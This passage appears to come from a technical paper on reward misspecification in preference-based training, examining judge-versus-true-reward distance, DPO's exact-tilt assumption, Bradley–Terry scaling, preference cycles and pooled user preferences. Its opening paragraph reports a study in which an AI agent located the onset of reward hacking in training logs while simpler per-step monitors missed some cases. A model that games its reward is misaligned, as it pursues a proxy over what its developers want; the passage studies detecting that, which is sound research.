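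Wang, Hao and colleagues instead gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent's best version placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the reference in five of six runs, and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. A developer can use such methods to detect that an old radius no longer applies, but not to determine a new one.

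### The corrected judge and the exact tilt

The envelope's guarantee also requires the recalibrated reward r to lie in the ball. In the clinical experiment, the instructions allowed the editor to remove, rewrite or reweight any criterion, and all six rubrics were complete rewrites. The recalibrated reward stays in the ball because the auditor still gives nine scores from 0 to 2 and the ball contains every reward on that scale.

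With a tighter ball, even an accurate correction can break the assumption. Suppose the judge overrates every output by 2 points. The error has no variance, so the true reward lies in the variance ball however small M is. If the developer then corrects the scores of half the outputs, weighted by their probability under π_j, the change from j to r has a standard deviation of 1. The recalibrated reward is outside every ball with M below 1, and training on it favours the uncorrected outputs only because they are still overrated. Subtracting the average error from all the scores first would avoid this.

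The theorems also assume that training reaches the exact tilt π_r. DPO's theoretical optimum is this tilt when the preferences in its data follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a slightly better output wins only slightly more than half the time. But the clinical experiment treats the higher-scoring note as the certain winner whenever the scores differ by more than 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.9. No finite tilt fits such certain preferences exactly, so the number of updates determines how far the policy moves. This also affects the envelope sampler, which uses a model trained this way in place of π_j.

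One of the simpler bounds survives inexact training. Let μ be the policy that training actually produces, and let g be the amount by which its KL-regularised objective under r falls short of the optimum. Then

J_h(π_h) − J_h(μ) ≤ g + osc(h − r).

Replacing r with h changes each policy's value by the average of h − r under that policy, and the averages for two policies can differ by at most the oscillation of h − r. The bound has separate terms for imperfect optimisation and an imperfect judge, but both are difficult to measure for text.

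### Shared units and a single true reward

The distance between the judge and the true reward is meaningful only if both use the same units. In the clinical experiment, one score measures completeness and the other quality, although both run from 0 to 1. Part of the gap between them therefore reflects the choice of scales. A developer can partly correct for this by adjusting β, but if the judge exaggerates some differences and understates others, no single β will correct both errors.

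Human comparisons do not determine the scale either. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the rewards of two responses is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. The difference is 2.2 if 90% prefer the first and 4.6 if 99% do. It measures how consistently people choose, not how much harm a bad choice does. If nearly everyone noticed a clumsy sentence but physicians disagreed about a dangerous dose, the fitted reward would treat the clumsy sentence as the larger fault.

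People's comparisons may not correspond to any reward function. Ye and colleagues list three unrealistic assumptions behind models that assume a reward function: that preferences are transitive, that they do not depend on the context of the conversation, and that people are perfectly rational. Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can produce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Widening the ball of rewards would not help, because it would still contain only reward functions. A set of preference probabilities, like the one that Li, Gaur and Aggarwal use, can include the cycle.

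Wang and colleagues average rewards over users, which requires a common unit for different people's preferences. Even with such a unit, pooled comparisons may not recover the average. Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B by 1 point, and 30% prefer B to A by 4 points. B is better on average by 0.5 points. But if each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data ranks A higher. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

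Ye and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any reward model of the wrong form. They divide the trained policy's expected loss into a part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, which their method reduces, and a part that stays the same even with unlimited data. The argument for minimising the coverage factor, by contrast, assumes that the recalibration error goes to zero as labels accumulate. A developer who widens the ball to cover the permanent error must decide whose judgements count as the true reward, which statistics alone cannot settle.
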